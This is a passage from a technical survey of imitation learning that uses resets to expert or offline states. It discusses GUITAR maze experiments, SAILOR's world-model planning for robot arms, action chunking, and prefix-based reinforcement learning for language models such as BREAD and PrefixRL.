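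The paper interprets the condition as a trade-off between coverage and how well the policy class suits the states in the data. But ε_mix appears on both sides and cancels, so the condition depends only on C_B and the sample sizes. With 100 expert pairs and 10,000 offline pairs, C_B must be below about 1.42. With 10,000 expert pairs and a million offline pairs, it must be below about 1.04, so the offline policy would have to visit nearly the same states as the target policy, in nearly the same proportions. Even if C_B is 1, the predicted benefit shrinks to zero as expert data accumulate. This prediction is wrong for a misspecified learner. On the ledge, for example, the right reset states add 0.6 however many demonstrations the learner has.

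The original definition of C_B has another problem. If the learner cannot reach some expert states, offline data from its own robot will not contain them, and C_B is infinite. The published version of the corollary therefore defines C_B by how well the offline data cover π_best's states instead of the expert's. However, the performance difference lemma still averages over the expert's states. Switching to π_best's states in the proof sketch adds a term for the distance between the two distributions, which the corollary's condition omits. An advantage can be as large as H, so over H steps this term can be as large as H² times the distance. It is largest when π_best takes a different route from the expert, which is also when other reset states should help most. The general argument for covering π_best's states therefore rests on the simpler bound for exact resets and on experiments.

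### A maze with the expert's route blocked

In the experiments, Espinosa-Dice and colleagues compared GUITAR with ordinary IRL and with FILTER, which here always reset to expert states. GUITAR reset only to offline data, not to the mixture used in the theory. They also compared it with behavior cloning, trained either on the expert data alone or on both datasets together.

In the first task, a simulated four-legged ant had to walk through a small maze from a start on one side to a goal on the other. Two corridors connected them, one at the top and one at the bottom. In the expert's maze, a wall blocked the bottom corridor, so the expert took the top one and earned a reward of 1.0. In the learner's maze, a wall blocked the top corridor, so the learner could reach the goal only through the bottom one, for a reward of 0.9. The two routes shared little except the start and the goal.

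Espinosa-Dice and colleagues trained the expert by reinforcement learning and recorded 100,000 state-action pairs. For the offline data, they trained a second policy in the learner's maze and recorded another 100,000 pairs from it. Over 10 runs of about 1.25 million steps, GUITAR was the only interactive method to solve the maze. FILTER could practice walking to the goal from the top corridor, but it had no way to get to that corridor from the start.

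The comparison may exaggerate FILTER's disadvantage. The expert's route passed through a corner that was solid wall in the learner's maze, so the learner's ant could not stand at some of the recorded expert positions. A version of FILTER that discarded those positions, or began some episodes at the usual starting point, would have been a stronger baseline.

The reward also used unusually little information. For every IRL method, the reward chooser's only input was the ant's x-coordinate, its position along the line from the start side to the goal side. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues explain that the goal is to cross the maze, even if the learner and the expert do so differently. Using only x probably also made exploration harder, because on either route the ant must first walk up or down without getting closer to the goal side, and a reward based on x cannot reflect progress there. GUITAR's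 resets placed the ant beyond that stretch.

### Matching the expert's value without its behavior

GUITAR's ant walked through a corridor the expert never entered. None of its episodes resembled the expert's, so it failed completely by trajectory error. It succeeded under IRL because the game compares total rewards, and every candidate reward here was a function of x. The method matches the expert's value under a class of rewards, so it matches the expert's behavior only to the extent that those rewards depend on it.

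The choice of reward class therefore determines what the learner has to preserve, and a class that is too rich can remove a misspecified learner's incentive to do what it can. Suppose the class had contained two rewards, one that pays 1 for reaching the goal side and one that pays 1 for entering the top corridor from the start. The expert earns 1 under both. The learner earns nothing under the second, whatever it does, so its worst-case gap is 1 whether or not it reaches the goal side, and the game would give it no reason to finish the maze.

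A reward class that is too small has the opposite problem. The theory requires the class to contain the true reward, but the true reward in this maze was 1.0 for one corridor and 0.9 for the other, which no function of x alone can express. This did no harm because only one corridor was open to the learner. If both had been open, the learned reward would have given it no reason to prefer the better one. If the expert had avoided the bottom corridor because people were working there, the learner could not have found that out from x.

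Someone who knew the task selected the x-coordinate. They had to know which differences from the expert were acceptable, which demonstrations alone do not show. The same problem arises with a human demonstrator whenever the learner needs a different route, because the demonstrations do not show whether the original route was part of the task or just a convenient way to do it.

### A time limit and different bodies

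In a second version of the small maze, the learner's episodes ended after 50 steps, before it could reach the second half. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues present this as a stand-in for a safety rule, such as one that keeps a kitchen robot away from the stove. GUITAR's offline data were the expert's episodes, cut off at the same limit, while FILTER reset to states from the expert's whole route. This time the reward chooser saw everything the ant observed. In five runs of up to 250,000 steps, GUITAR learned faster than FILTER, but by a smaller margin than in the blocked maze, where the expert's route was of little use to the learner.

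This test is a cleaner comparison of reset states, because GUITAR's were a subset of FILTER's. It also suggests removing the demonstration states that the learner is known to be unable to reach, an easy precaution that needs no second dataset.

In the third test, Espinosa-Dice and colleagues changed the learner's body by shifting the joint ranges of a simulated ant and humanoid and resizing their body parts. For example, the ant's hips could turn from −20° to 40° instead of −30° to 30°, and its leg segments were 38% larger. The expert kept the standard body. FILTER could not run, because placing the new body in an expert's state would have required deforming it. GUITAR reset to states from a good policy trained on the new body, and in five runs of a million steps it learned faster than ordinary IRL on both robots. Both versions of behavior cloning did poorly.

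These tests changed the maze, the episode length or the body rather than restricting the policy class, so the expert and learner acted in different environments. The main theorem compares policies in a single environment, so the tests support its general idea more than its bound.

A larger reservation is that, in all three tests, the reset states came from what Espinosa-Dice and colleagues treat as the best realizable policy. For the blocked maze and the altered bodies, they trained this policy on the learner's version of the task using the task's reward, which an imitation learner does not have. The results therefore show how much the right reset states can help but leave open how to get them.

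A user with such data might not need GUITAR. The recordings included actions as well as states, and the learner could perform those actions, so cloning the offline policy would be an ordinary realizable problem with 100,000 examples. The tests did not include cloning from the offline data alone. They included only cloning from the expert's data and from both datasets together, which mixes two incompatible sets of actions. GUITAR's advantage should be clearest when the offline behavior passes through useful states but isn't worth copying, as in play data. No test with a handicapped learner used such data, so there is no measurement of how quickly the benefit shrinks as coverage gets worse.

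### Part of the route can be enough

A learner may not need to cover all of π_best's states. A robot that moves an object, for example, can approach it in many ways and needs precision only at the moment of contact. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues tested this idea in the two large ant mazes, without handicapping the learner. They split the public demonstrations into episodes shorter than 500 steps and episodes of 500 steps or more, and reset to states from one group or the other. Each method began with 10,000 steps of behavior cloning.

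Over 10 runs, resetting to states from the short episodes worked about as well as resetting to states from all of them, while resetting to states from the long episodes failed to solve the mazes. The short episodes' states were more concentrated near the goals. A coverage coefficient cannot explain this result, since dropping states from the reset distribution cannot improve the coefficient for a policy that visits them all. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues leave open what makes some subsets better than others.

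States near the goal are a plausible choice, because a learner that starts there finds the reward quickly and can then work backwards, as PSDP does. *A Balanced Data Diet* (2026) reports a similar pattern in reinforcement learning for a robot arm that inserts a rod into a hole. Training normally began from a mixture of three groups of states: the arm reaching, the arm with a stable grasp, and states near the goal. The experiment removed one group at a time and measured the success rate from each remaining group, averaged over three runs.

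| Starting states in training | From a stable grasp | From reaching | From near the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three groups | 99.5 | 96.0 | 100.0 |
| No reaching states | 99.4 | – | 100.0 |
| No stable grasps | – | 63.8 | 81.3 |
| No states near the goal | 0.0 | 0.0 | – |

Without states near the goal, the arm learned nothing. Removing the reaching states did not affect its success when starting from the other two groups, although the test does not show whether it could still succeed from reaching states. When stable grasps were removed, one of the three runs collapsed and the other two did well, so the averages are less informative.

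States near the goal are useful to a misspecified learner only if it can reach them. In the blocked maze, FILTER had many expert states near the goal, but they were at the end of a corridor the learner could not enter from its starting position.

### Little expert data and no resets

In the last experiment, the simulator could not load arbitrary states. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues also limited the demonstrations to the smallest amount from which ordinary IRL could still learn, less than one full episode per robot. The offline data came from the expert's policy with some actions replaced at random. The experiment therefore tested learning from scarce data, not learning with a handicap that kept the learner from matching the expert.

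A cloned policy replaced resets by acting first, and the learner then took over. FILTER's clone was trained on the expert's partial episode, and GUITAR's on that episode plus the offline data. A clone's performance served as a rough measure of how well its states covered the expert's. Over five runs per robot, the learner did better when it took over from a better clone. On the humanoid, the clone performed poorly, and changing the starting states brought no observable gain. A clone that falls after a few steps cannot take the learner to the later states it needs to practice.

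## 2024–2026: Search around a cloned policy in robotics

When a simulator could not load arbitrary states, Espinosa-Dice and colleagues first ran a cloned policy to bring the learner to new starting points. Physical robots always have this restriction. A program can move an arm's joints to a recorded position, but it cannot put a tipping cup back in mid-air or restore the speed of a sliding block. The survey *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on physical robots as often slow, expensive and potentially unsafe.

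A learned model of the environment, or *world model*, can stand in for resets. HyPER loads expert states into such a model during training. A robot can also start the model from its current camera images and try out hundreds of continuations before it moves. This search begins only in states the robot has reached by itself, so no computation goes to states that only the expert could reach.

### How SAILOR corrects a clone

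Jain and colleagues built their 2025 system SAILOR ("Searching Across Imagined Latents Online for Recovery") on this idea. Its base policy, cloned from the expert, is a *diffusion policy*, a network that turns random noise into a plan of actions through many small adjustments. The world model compresses camera images and joint readings into a list of numbers, called the latent state, and predicts how an action would change it. A reward model r scores latent states by how much they resemble the expert's, and a critic V estimates the total score from a given state onward.

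Before each movement, SAILOR does the following:

1. The base policy proposes eight actions.
2. The planner draws 256 random corrections and adds each one to the proposal.
3. The world model predicts the latent states z₀ to z₈ that each corrected plan would produce.
4. The planner scores each plan by r(z₀) + γr(z₁) + … + γ⁷r(z₇) + γ⁸V(z₈), where γ = 0.997.
5. It shifts its random draws toward the best corrections and repeats the search, for six rounds in total.
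6. The robot carries out only the first action of the corrected plan, then starts again from the new camera images.

Each real step therefore takes about 12,300 imagined steps. If a gripper misses a handle, the clone may pull anyway because the demonstrations contain no misses. The planner can find a correction that brings the gripper back to the handle, since the resulting states would look more like the expert's.

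Training begins with the clone acting alone for about 20% of the allowed interaction, which supplies the first data on its mistakes. The other components then learn from equal amounts of the expert's and the robot's own data. In each later round, the full system acts for 3,500 steps and the models train on the data it collects. The reward model learns as in IRL, but it updates only once per 100 world model updates, which keeps training stable.

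SAILOR also retrains the base policy every ten rounds. The planner computes corrected actions for the 64 most recent episodes, and the base policy clones them along with the demonstrations. This is a DAgger update with the planner in place of the human expert. With a budget of 500,000 steps, SAILOR performs about 11 of these updates.

### What the tests found

Jain and colleagues tested SAILOR on 12 simulated tasks for a robot arm with two cameras. People recorded the demonstrations by steering the arm. The table lists some of the tasks, each run with three different numbers of demonstrations.

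| Task | Demonstrations | Longest episode (steps) | Interaction (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a door | 1, 3, 5 | 200 | 100,000 |
| Lift a block | 5, 10, 15 | 100 | 100,000 |
| Stack two blocks | 15, 20, 25 | 150 | 300,000 |
| Put a cereal box in a bin | 20, 25, 30 | 150 | 500,000 |
| Fit a square tool into a slot | 50, 75, 100 | 200 | 500,000 |
| Put bread and a can in their bins | 50, 75, 100 | 400 | 500,000 |

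SAILOR had a higher success rate than the diffusion policy on every task and with every number of demonstrations, averaged over three training runs with 50 test episodes each. The gap was especially large with few demonstrations. On three of the tasks, Jain and colleagues trained the diffusion policy on up to 200 demonstrations. Its success rate leveled off after about 100 and stayed below that of SAILOR, which used a fifth to a tenth as many.

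The gain requires more interaction instead of more human time. The square tool's 500,000 steps are at least 2,500 episodes, and training for that long took 36 hours on one graphics processor. At ten actions a second, a real arm would move for about 14 hours, and someone would have to put the tool back after each episode. Training without the world model requires even more interaction. A version of IRL that changed the diffusion policy directly did not catch up even with five times as much.

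Performance fell when Jain and colleagues removed the initial period with the clone acting alone, the use of expert data in the world model, or the retraining of the base policy. They also tested whether a more thorough search would exploit flaws in the reward model. Success rose with the number of sampled corrections up to the 256 used in training, and did not fall with eight times as many.

### Missing data or a limited policy

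Jain and colleagues attribute cloning errors to several causes, including too few demonstrations and misspecification, but their tests do not isolate either one. The large gains with few demonstrations suggest that SAILOR mainly makes up for missing data. The clone's plateau after 100 demonstrations looks more like approximation error, though missing data could also explain it. People who steer a robot arm successfully rarely show how to recover from a missed grasp, so another hundred successful demonstrations may add almost nothing about the states where the clone fails. DAgger's kart-racing learner had the same problem, and expert labels on the states it visited fixed it.

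SAILOR also enlarges the policy class. The base policy receives only the current and previous observations, while the planner can also use information from earlier in the episode, carried in the world model's latent state. The planner can also choose actions the clone would never produce. Testing the retrained base policy without the planner would help show whether its class cannot represent the recoveries or the original clone only lacked examples of them. If the retrained policy matched the full system, the clone had only lacked examples.

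No task had a learner physically weaker than its demonstrator. In the ledge example, SAILOR's critic could overvalue the ledge, much as expert bootstrapping would, because the critic learns partly from the expert's recorded jump. The robot's own falls would lower that estimate, however.

The clone may also have been at a disadvantage because it made a new plan at every step and blended the first action with predictions from earlier plans. Most cloned robot policies instead use *action chunking*, which means they carry out several planned actions before taking a new observation.

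### Acting without looking

On some tasks, this change makes a large difference. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of running diffusion policies trained on human demonstrations. The table gives success rates in percent for a set of 90 tasks and for three individual tasks.

| How the policy acts | 90 tasks (Libero-90) | Can | Square tool | Hanging a tool |
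|---|---|---|---|---|
| New action from the latest observation | 68.9 | 83.7 | 69.0 | 28.0 |
| Chunks of actions | 89.2 | 97.2 | 85.4 | 75.2 |
| New action from an older observation | 94.0 | 93.5 | 80.8 | 51.6 |
| New action, with a random delay each time | 93.6 | 96.7 | 82.4 | 71.8 |
| Average of current and earlier predictions | 92.7 | 96.2 | 80.6 | 42.2 |

The last row resembles the blending in SAILOR's baseline, although the averaging may differ. On the can and square tool tasks, both of which SAILOR also tested, its scores are within five points of chunking's. The handicap was therefore probably small on those two tasks, but it can be large, as the tool-hanging result shows.

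*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* explains the benefit of chunking through stability. Suppose two copies of a robot start in states x₁ and x₁′ and receive the commands u and u′. The environment is stable in the required sense if, for some C ≥ 1 and some ρ between 0 and 1,

‖xₜ − xₜ′‖ ≤ Cρᵗ⁻¹‖x₁ − x₁′‖ + C Σₖ ρᵗ⁻¹⁻ᵏ‖uₖ − uₖ′‖, for k = 1, …, t − 1.

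The effect of a wrong command thus fades with time. With C = 1 and ρ = 0.5, a command that is off by 1 cm at every step never moves the arm more than 2 cm from where it should be. Many robot arms come close to this condition because a fast built-in controller pulls the hand toward the position the policy outputs.

A cloned policy can undo this stability. If it responds to a small deviation with a slightly wrong correction, the next deviation may be larger, and the error can grow exponentially even though the arm itself is stable. The policy cannot respond during a chunk, so the built-in controller has time to damp the error. The paper proves that with long enough chunks, the squared error over a whole episode is at most a constant times the policy's squared error on the demonstrations. The constant does not depend on the horizon, and the required chunk length grows only logarithmically with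 the constants that describe stability. Predicting a chunk but executing only its first action does not give this guarantee.

This result is also useful for a misspecified learner. The learner's error on the demonstrations cannot reach zero, but chunking keeps that error from compounding. The result depends on the stability assumption, which excludes the narrow path, where the learner cannot recover from a fall.

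Lazzati and colleagues dispute that chunking works by shortening the horizon. On the 90 tasks, a policy that acted on an observation from several steps earlier did better than chunking, even though it still made a decision at every step. They suggest that older observations are more reliable because the robot had strayed less from the demonstrations when it made them. For smooth, predictable environments, they prove that an error of ε per step can grow to the order of 2ᴴε if the policy acts on the latest observation. With chunks or delays of k steps, the bound is of order (k + 1)^(H/k)·ε if the policy predicts all the actions in a chunk equally well. For H = 100, the factor falls from about 10³⁰ to 2.6 × 10¹⁰ with k = 10 and to 2,601 with k = 50, which is still too large to guarantee much.

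Delay alone did not explain the results for hanging a tool. Random delays came much closer to chunking on that task, which Lazzati and colleagues attribute to averaging. Each delay uses a different prediction learned by the same network, and mixing them reduces the effect of errors in any one prediction.

### An expert with a memory

Human demonstrators also do things that a policy with a short memory cannot copy. They often pause for several steps between reaching a drawer handle and pulling it. The camera images barely change during this time, so a policy that sees only one or two of them cannot tell whether the pause has just begun or should be over. The resulting mistakes are approximation error, which more demonstrations of the same pause will not remove.

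*Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* tests how much this matters. Its policies received two frames, predicted 15 actions and executed between 1 and 15 of them before the next observation. With human demonstrations, the policies did best on all four simulated tasks when they executed an intermediate number of actions. When the demonstrations came from an expert that needed no more memory than the policies had, executing one action at a time was best or nearly best. Adding pauses and hidden plans to the scripted expert for a furniture-assembly task restored the advantage of executing more actions at a time.

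They also tried to reduce compounding error directly. With only 100 demonstrations, even the policy that imitated the memoryless expert worked best when it executed four actions at a time, so compounding error matters when data are scarce. Going from 200 to 1,000 demonstrations only slightly changed the best number of actions to execute at a time. Three rounds of a DAgger variant, each with 40 corrections from the expert, also had little effect. The corrections fixed missed insertions, but policies trained on the expert with hidden plans still lined up the table leg over and over without picking it up. The new labels came from an expert with the same hidden plans, so the short-memory policies could not reproduce them any better than the old ones.

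A longer memory can directly reduce the policy's approximation error. With 1,000 demonstrations from the scripted expert with hidden plans, policies with a memory of 12 to 20 frames reached 93.2% success while executing fewer than four actions at a time. The best two-frame policy reached 90.6% while executing six at a time. On a real robot that had to shake a single pill out of a bottle, the best two-frame policy succeeded in 75% of trials and an eight-frame policy in 90%. With 20 trials each, that difference could be due to chance. A twelve-frame policy did worse than the eight-frame one, succeeding in 75% of trials, because a larger policy class needs more data.

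The researchers conclude that the expert's memory matters more than compounding error, but the evidence is mixed. Lazzati and colleagues found little correlation across tasks between how much a demonstrator relied on memory and how much chunking helped. The stability paper reports that chunking greatly improved performance on tool hanging even though the expert used no memory. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* suggests that this result may be due to the small dataset of 100 demonstrations or to the removal of the expert's failed attempts, which could make the remaining demonstrations look as if they depended on hidden information.

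### Disturbing the expert on purpose

Chunking fails if the environment is unstable, as when a robot balances on two legs. In the worst case, no offline method using ordinary demonstrations can keep errors from growing exponentially in such environments, so the stability paper changes how the demonstrations are collected. While the expert acts, the system adds a little random noise to some of the commands sent to the robot but records the commands the expert intended. The demonstrations then include small deviations and the expert's responses to them.

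The recording has to leave out the noise, or the learner would copy it. Some demonstrations must also be free of noise, because noise shifts the expert's average path and a policy trained only on noisy episodes would learn the shifted path. On a simulated half-cheetah, enough noise worked about as well as methods that go back to the expert repeatedly, and on a humanoid it was more reliable than those methods.

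This approach needs only one round of data collection, unlike DAgger, and doesn't require the learner to practice, as SAILOR does. It assumes that the expert can recover from the disturbances and that the learner stays close enough to the expert for those examples to be relevant. A learner with a different body or a much weaker policy class may immediately reach states that the examples don't cover.

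### Small corrections to a frozen clone

SAILOR is a *residual* method, meaning that it keeps a clone and adds corrections to the clone's actions. *Res-HIL* (2026) notes that in most earlier residual methods, the robot has to find useful corrections by exploring. This can take a long time on a real robot, so several recent systems narrow the search.

*When, Where, and What to Correct* (2026) uses a few human interventions to do so. From them, the system learns to recognize when a person would soon intervene and in which directions the corrections moved the robot. Reinforcement learning then chooses corrections only at those moments and in those directions, while the clone stays unchanged. After two rounds of practice, average success rose from 33.3% to 75.0%. The method needs human corrections and a task reward, neither of which SAILOR uses.

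An even smaller search changes only the random noise from which a diffusion policy generates its plans. *Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Robot Policies* describes testing fixed noise vectors and keeping the one that earns the most reward. This improved performance on 38 of 43 tasks without training any network. In a cup-pushing test on the project's page, *You've Got a Golden Ticket*, the original policy succeeded 40% of the time, and a search over ten vectors with five episodes each found one that succeeded every time. Since the network never changes, the search can only select among behaviors the clone already has. Its success suggests that some clones have enough data and capacity but fail because they select the wrong behavior.

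### Planning on a real robot

*Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation* (Han, Nemekhbold and colleagues, 2026) applied a design similar to SAILOR's to physical robot arms. Its system, MPAIL2, also plans in a learned world model with a learned reward, but it starts from scratch instead of from a cloned policy, and it is given the expert's observations without the actions. The table compares MPAIL2's success rates, in percent, with those of a diffusion policy that did receive the actions.

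| Task | Cloning | MPAIL2, best saved version | MPAIL2, final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push a block | 94 | 100 | 62 |
| Pick up and place an object | 12 | 82 | 68 |
| Put a mug on a plate | 34 | 55 | 35 |

Pick-and-place took less than 40 minutes of training, including the time to reset the scene. Early on, the robot behaved like a cloned policy and continued the demonstrated motion after missing the object. After about ten minutes, it had learned to retry the grasp. Without the planner, the best version succeeded only 16% of the time, and with the world model removed as well, it never succeeded.

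Han and colleagues used success labels to pick the best versions after training, so the results for those versions overstate how well the method works. The final versions still clearly beat cloning on pick-and-place, but not on the other two tasks. An operator had to put the objects back between episodes. MPAIL2 does not use the expert's actions, so it might suit a learner that cannot repeat them, but the demonstrations in these tests showed the same robot that was learning.

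Training the world model beforehand can save time on the robot, but it requires a great deal of simulated data. *Simulation Distillation* (2026) used 100,000 simulated episodes per task. It mixed in weaker policies and random disturbances, so only about 36% of the actions were optimal and the training data also included the consequences of mistakes.

### Rebuilding the scene in a simulator

If a program can reconstruct the scene of a demonstration in simulation, the learner can use resets that a physical robot does not allow. *RESET* (2026) builds a simulated world from a single demonstration and uses it to improve the robot's skills. On eight tasks with objects in new positions, it succeeded 97.0% of the time, compared with 8% for replaying the demonstration and 49.8% for a diffusion policy trained on 100 of the system's own successful trajectories per task. The diffusion policy did worst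 on tasks that required precise grasps or placements.

Besides the demonstration, the system relies on ready-made programming interfaces and prior information about contacts. The demonstration mattered for defining success. In one task, a criterion based on the text description "carton on box" accepted a program that knocked the carton flat every time. The criterion derived from the demonstration required the carton to stand upright and rejected all of those attempts.

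A more basic problem with loading recorded states into a simulator is that they may be physically impossible. *Gen2Dex* (2026) trains simulated robot hands from artificially generated videos, in which the fingers often pass through the object. Resetting to the raw poses solved none of ten tasks, because the simulator pushed hand and object apart violently. Converting the frames to physically possible states and resetting to random ones solved five. Moving the reset point gradually backwards from near the end of the demonstration, as HyPER did in the large mazes, worked better still.

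Starting states can also be generated without an expert. *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a program to generate starting states with a wide variety of contacts between robot and object. From these states, its robots learn long manipulation tasks, including how to recover from mistakes, without demonstrations. The method requires a simulator and a known reward, and it uses a large amount of computation in place of an expert's guidance about which states matter.

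## 2023–2026: Resetting language models to prefixes of demonstrations

A language model can continue from any text, whereas a simulator may reject a recorded pose as physically impossible. The model's state is the text so far, made up of *tokens* (words or parts of words). To reset the model to the middle of a demonstration, a program gives it the opening of the demonstrated text, called a *prefix*, and lets it write the rest.

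### A worked solution cut in three places

Suppose the problem is to find the remainder when 1! + 2! + … + 100! is divided by 15. A teacher's solution has three steps, and how much work is left for the learner depends on which step the solution is cut after.

| Prefix the learner receives | What it still has to do |
|---|---|
| None | Notice that most terms do not matter, add the others and divide |
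| "Every factorial from 5! on is a multiple of 15." | Add 1! to 4! and divide |
| The same, plus "1! + 2! + 3! + 4! = 33." | Divide 33 by 15 |
| The same, plus "33 = 2 × 15 + 3." | Give the answer, 3 |

The first step contains the main idea, so the first cut makes the biggest difference. Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reuse your FLOPs*, saw this pattern on five hard math problems: a model's accuracy stayed near zero until the prefix reached a key step, then jumped.

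Resets take extra work when a model acts on something other than its own text, for example by running commands on a computer. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) recreates such a starting point by re-executing saved responses, so the model at least doesn't have to generate them again.

Nearly all of these methods observe a reward, which gives them an advantage over an imitation learner. For a math problem, a program compares the final answer with the correct one and gives 1 or 0. For a summary, a model trained on people's choices between pairs of texts gives the score. The expert only supplies starting states, as in PSDP. The results therefore test resets and local search, but not whether a learner can succeed from demonstrations alone.

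### Starting a summary in the middle

In *Learning to Generate Better Than Your LLM*, Chang, Brantley and colleagues (2023) introduced PPO++, an algorithm in which a second model, the guide, writes the opening of some texts and the learner continues them. The learner writes the other texts by itself. PPO++ updates the learner with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method that keeps each change to the policy small. Its guarantee is essentially Kakade and Langford's from 2002, with a loss that grows in proportion to H² and to the coverage coefficient C.

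The same paper's AggreVaTeD algorithm reverses the roles, so that the learner writes the opening and the guide finishes. A third algorithm, D²LOLS, runs AggreVaTeD for a while and then switches to PPO++, whereas LOLS mixes completions by the learner and the guide.

The gains were small. On Reddit posts, a judge model preferred PPO++'s summaries to reference summaries 55.0% of the time, compared with 54.3% for ordinary PPO and 49.0% for AggreVaTeD. Each method was trained only once. The guide was a copy of the learner from before reinforcement learning, so the learner could represent it, and it could lead the learner to few new states.

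Chang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Reset Policy Optimization for RLHF*, took the starting states from a dataset instead. Their algorithm, DR-PO, first trains a reward model on human preferences. It then repeats three steps:

1. Pick a text from the dataset and cut it at a random point.
2. Let the current model finish the text, and score the result with the reward model.
3. Update the model with PPO, with a KL penalty for straying from the model it started as.

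In the summary task, DR-PO started episodes from prefixes of human-written summaries. GPT-4 preferred its summaries to the human ones 70.2% of the time, compared with 62.3% for PPO, averaged over three runs. In single runs with different shares of resets, DR-PO's win rate was 60.7% with no resets, 66.5% when half the episodes began from a reset, and 68.5% when all did. The model had to write whole summaries at test time, so what it learned from the prefixes carried over. But the summaries were at most 53 tokens long, and supervised training had already taught the model to write similar openings.

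In theory, DR-PO comes within ε of any policy that the data cover, using on the order of H²r²C/ε² unlabeled texts, where r is the largest possible total reward. Coverage is hard to achieve for text because two texts that differ in one token never become the same text again, whereas a robot can reach the same state by two routes. Differences in probability between the target policy and the data therefore multiply with each token. If the target policy gives every token of a 53-token summary a probability 10% higher than the data do, C is at least 1.1⁵³, or about 156. For a 16,000-token chain of reasoning, a difference of only 1% per token raises this bound to about 10⁶⁹. The theorem also assumes that the critic's class contains the true action values, and Chang and colleagues leave misspecified models to future work.

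### A teacher that takes bigger steps

A large model can compute more per token than a small one, so its written reasoning may skip steps that the small model needs. In *BREAD*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained small models to imitate much larger models' solutions to 1,000 difficult questions. The accuracy of a model with 1.5 billion parameters on GPQA, a set of four-choice, graduate-level science questions, fell from 25.8% to 17.7%. With a wordier set of solutions, it fell to 12.1%. Random guessing would score 25%, so the model may often have failed to give a usable answer.

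In the paper's toy analysis, the learner starts at position 0 on a line and receives a reward of 1 for reaching position K within L moves. It can move only one place at a time, and its initial policy goes left or right at random. The expert always jumps two or more places. Cloning the expert teaches the learner nothing, because no setting of the learner's probabilities produces a jump. Ordinary reinforcement learning also fails unless L is on the order of K², the time a random walk takes to cover the distance. With at most e^(K²/4L) attempts, the probability that the learner never receives a reward is at least 1 − 2e^(−K²/4L).

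The remedy is for the learner to start at the expert's second-to-last position. Once it has wandered from there to the end, it memorizes the route, moves back to the expert's preceding position and repeats the process. If the expert makes T equal jumps and L is at least 5K²/T, then t attempts from each position produce a complete route with probability at least 1 − Te^(−t).

Suppose the expert covers 3,000 places in 1,000 jumps of three, and L is 45,000. An attempt from the start reaches the end with probability below 10⁻⁴³. With resets, the learner only has to cover three places at a time, and it succeeds within 45 moves at least 64% of the time. Fifteen attempts from each position, or 15,000 in all, produce a complete route with probability above 99.9%.

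This misspecification is favorable because the learner can walk to every place where the expert landed, even though it cannot make the expert's jumps. If a wall crossed the line, the learner would face the same problem as the ant in the blocked maze. The theorem also concerns a learner that memorizes and replays one successful route, whereas the practical algorithm trains a neural network.

That algorithm, BREAD, builds on GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples a group of answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If every answer is wrong, there is nothing to reinforce. In the tests, this happened at first for nearly half of the questions. BREAD handles each question as follows:

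1. Sample eight answers without help. If any is correct, train on this group.
2. Otherwise, divide the teacher's solution into ten parts, add the first five to the question and sample eight more answers.
3. If all of them fail, lengthen the prefix. If all succeed, shorten it. Each change halves the range still to search.
4. Stop when a group contains both right and wrong answers, and train on that group.

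The learner trains only on the tokens it generated. The table compares accuracy in percent on two sets of math problems. The middle column gives the best of three versions that cloned all or some of the teacher's solutions before GRPO.

| Model and problems | GRPO | Cloning, then GRPO | BREAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, MATH | 59.0 | 77.4 | 78.8 |
| 3 billion parameters, MATH | 68.1 | 84.6 | 84.3 |
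| 1.5 billion parameters, NuminaMath | 34.7 | 35.6 | 36.1 |
| 3 billion parameters, NuminaMath | 47.5 | 53.7 | 64.7 |

BREAD beats cloning by a large margin in only one of the four rows. On MATH, where cloning worked well, the prefixes barely changed the final accuracy. They did reduce the number of demonstrations used, since the 3-billion-parameter model needed the teacher's help on only 19.1% of the MATH problems and 36.7% of the NuminaMath problems. On NuminaMath, BREAD matched the final accuracy of cloning followed by GRPO in a quarter of the training steps. Zhang and colleagues estimate that this reduced computation by 75%, counting the extra attempts needed to find a prefix.

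The clearest test used 500 problems that a cloned model had failed three times each. After training on 400 of them, only BREAD improved substantially on the other 100. The share of problems on which every unaided attempt failed also kept falling, so the learner was getting better at solving problems without help. However, Zhang and colleagues point out that a learner may be unable to follow the teacher's argument even when given the entire solution.

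### From a prefix back to a blank page

A learner that always starts from a prefix of a demonstration gets no practice writing the prefix itself. If it stored separate probabilities for every state, training on what follows the prefix would not change how it begins. A neural network uses the same weights in every state, so this training can also improve its behavior in earlier states, but that isn't guaranteed.

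Setlur and colleagues tested this by training only on problems with prefixes. Accuracy rose first at prefix lengths near those used in training, then at shorter lengths, and eventually with no prefix. When training used only very long prefixes, the improvement took longer to spread, but accuracy without a prefix had still risen measurably after 800 training steps.

The full method, PrefixRL, obtains its demonstrations from the learner itself. It samples answers to a hard problem until one is correct, cuts that answer at three random points between 40% and 80% of its length, and trains on the three prefixed problems together with the original. The tests used 1,000 problems, each of which an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had failed 512 times. For the same total computation, including the search for correct answers, Llama's accuracy on these problems without prefixes was 45 percentage points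 higher after PrefixRL than after the strongest alternative, cloning the correct answers and then using reinforcement learning. For a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, the difference was 30 points.

The learner could use a different strategy from the one in the prefix. On one problem, more than half of the prefixes mentioned the Erdős–Gallai theorem, and at first the model used it in nearly 90% of its continuations. Training steadily reduced that share and increased the use of a different theorem that had initially appeared in under 2% of continuations. The same shift occurred when the model started without a prefix. This flexibility could help a learner that cannot carry out the expert's plan.

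PrefixRL's guarantee, for a version of the algorithm with a critic, is

J(best) − J(π̄) ≤ O( √( KL(expert ‖ starting model) / T ) + √( log(T|F|/δ) / N ) ).

Here T is the number of updates, N the number of completions per update, |F| the number of candidate critics and δ the chance of failure. The total reward is 0 or 1. If the correct answers took at most R attempts each, the divergence is of order log R, and log R is about 7.6 when R is 2,000.

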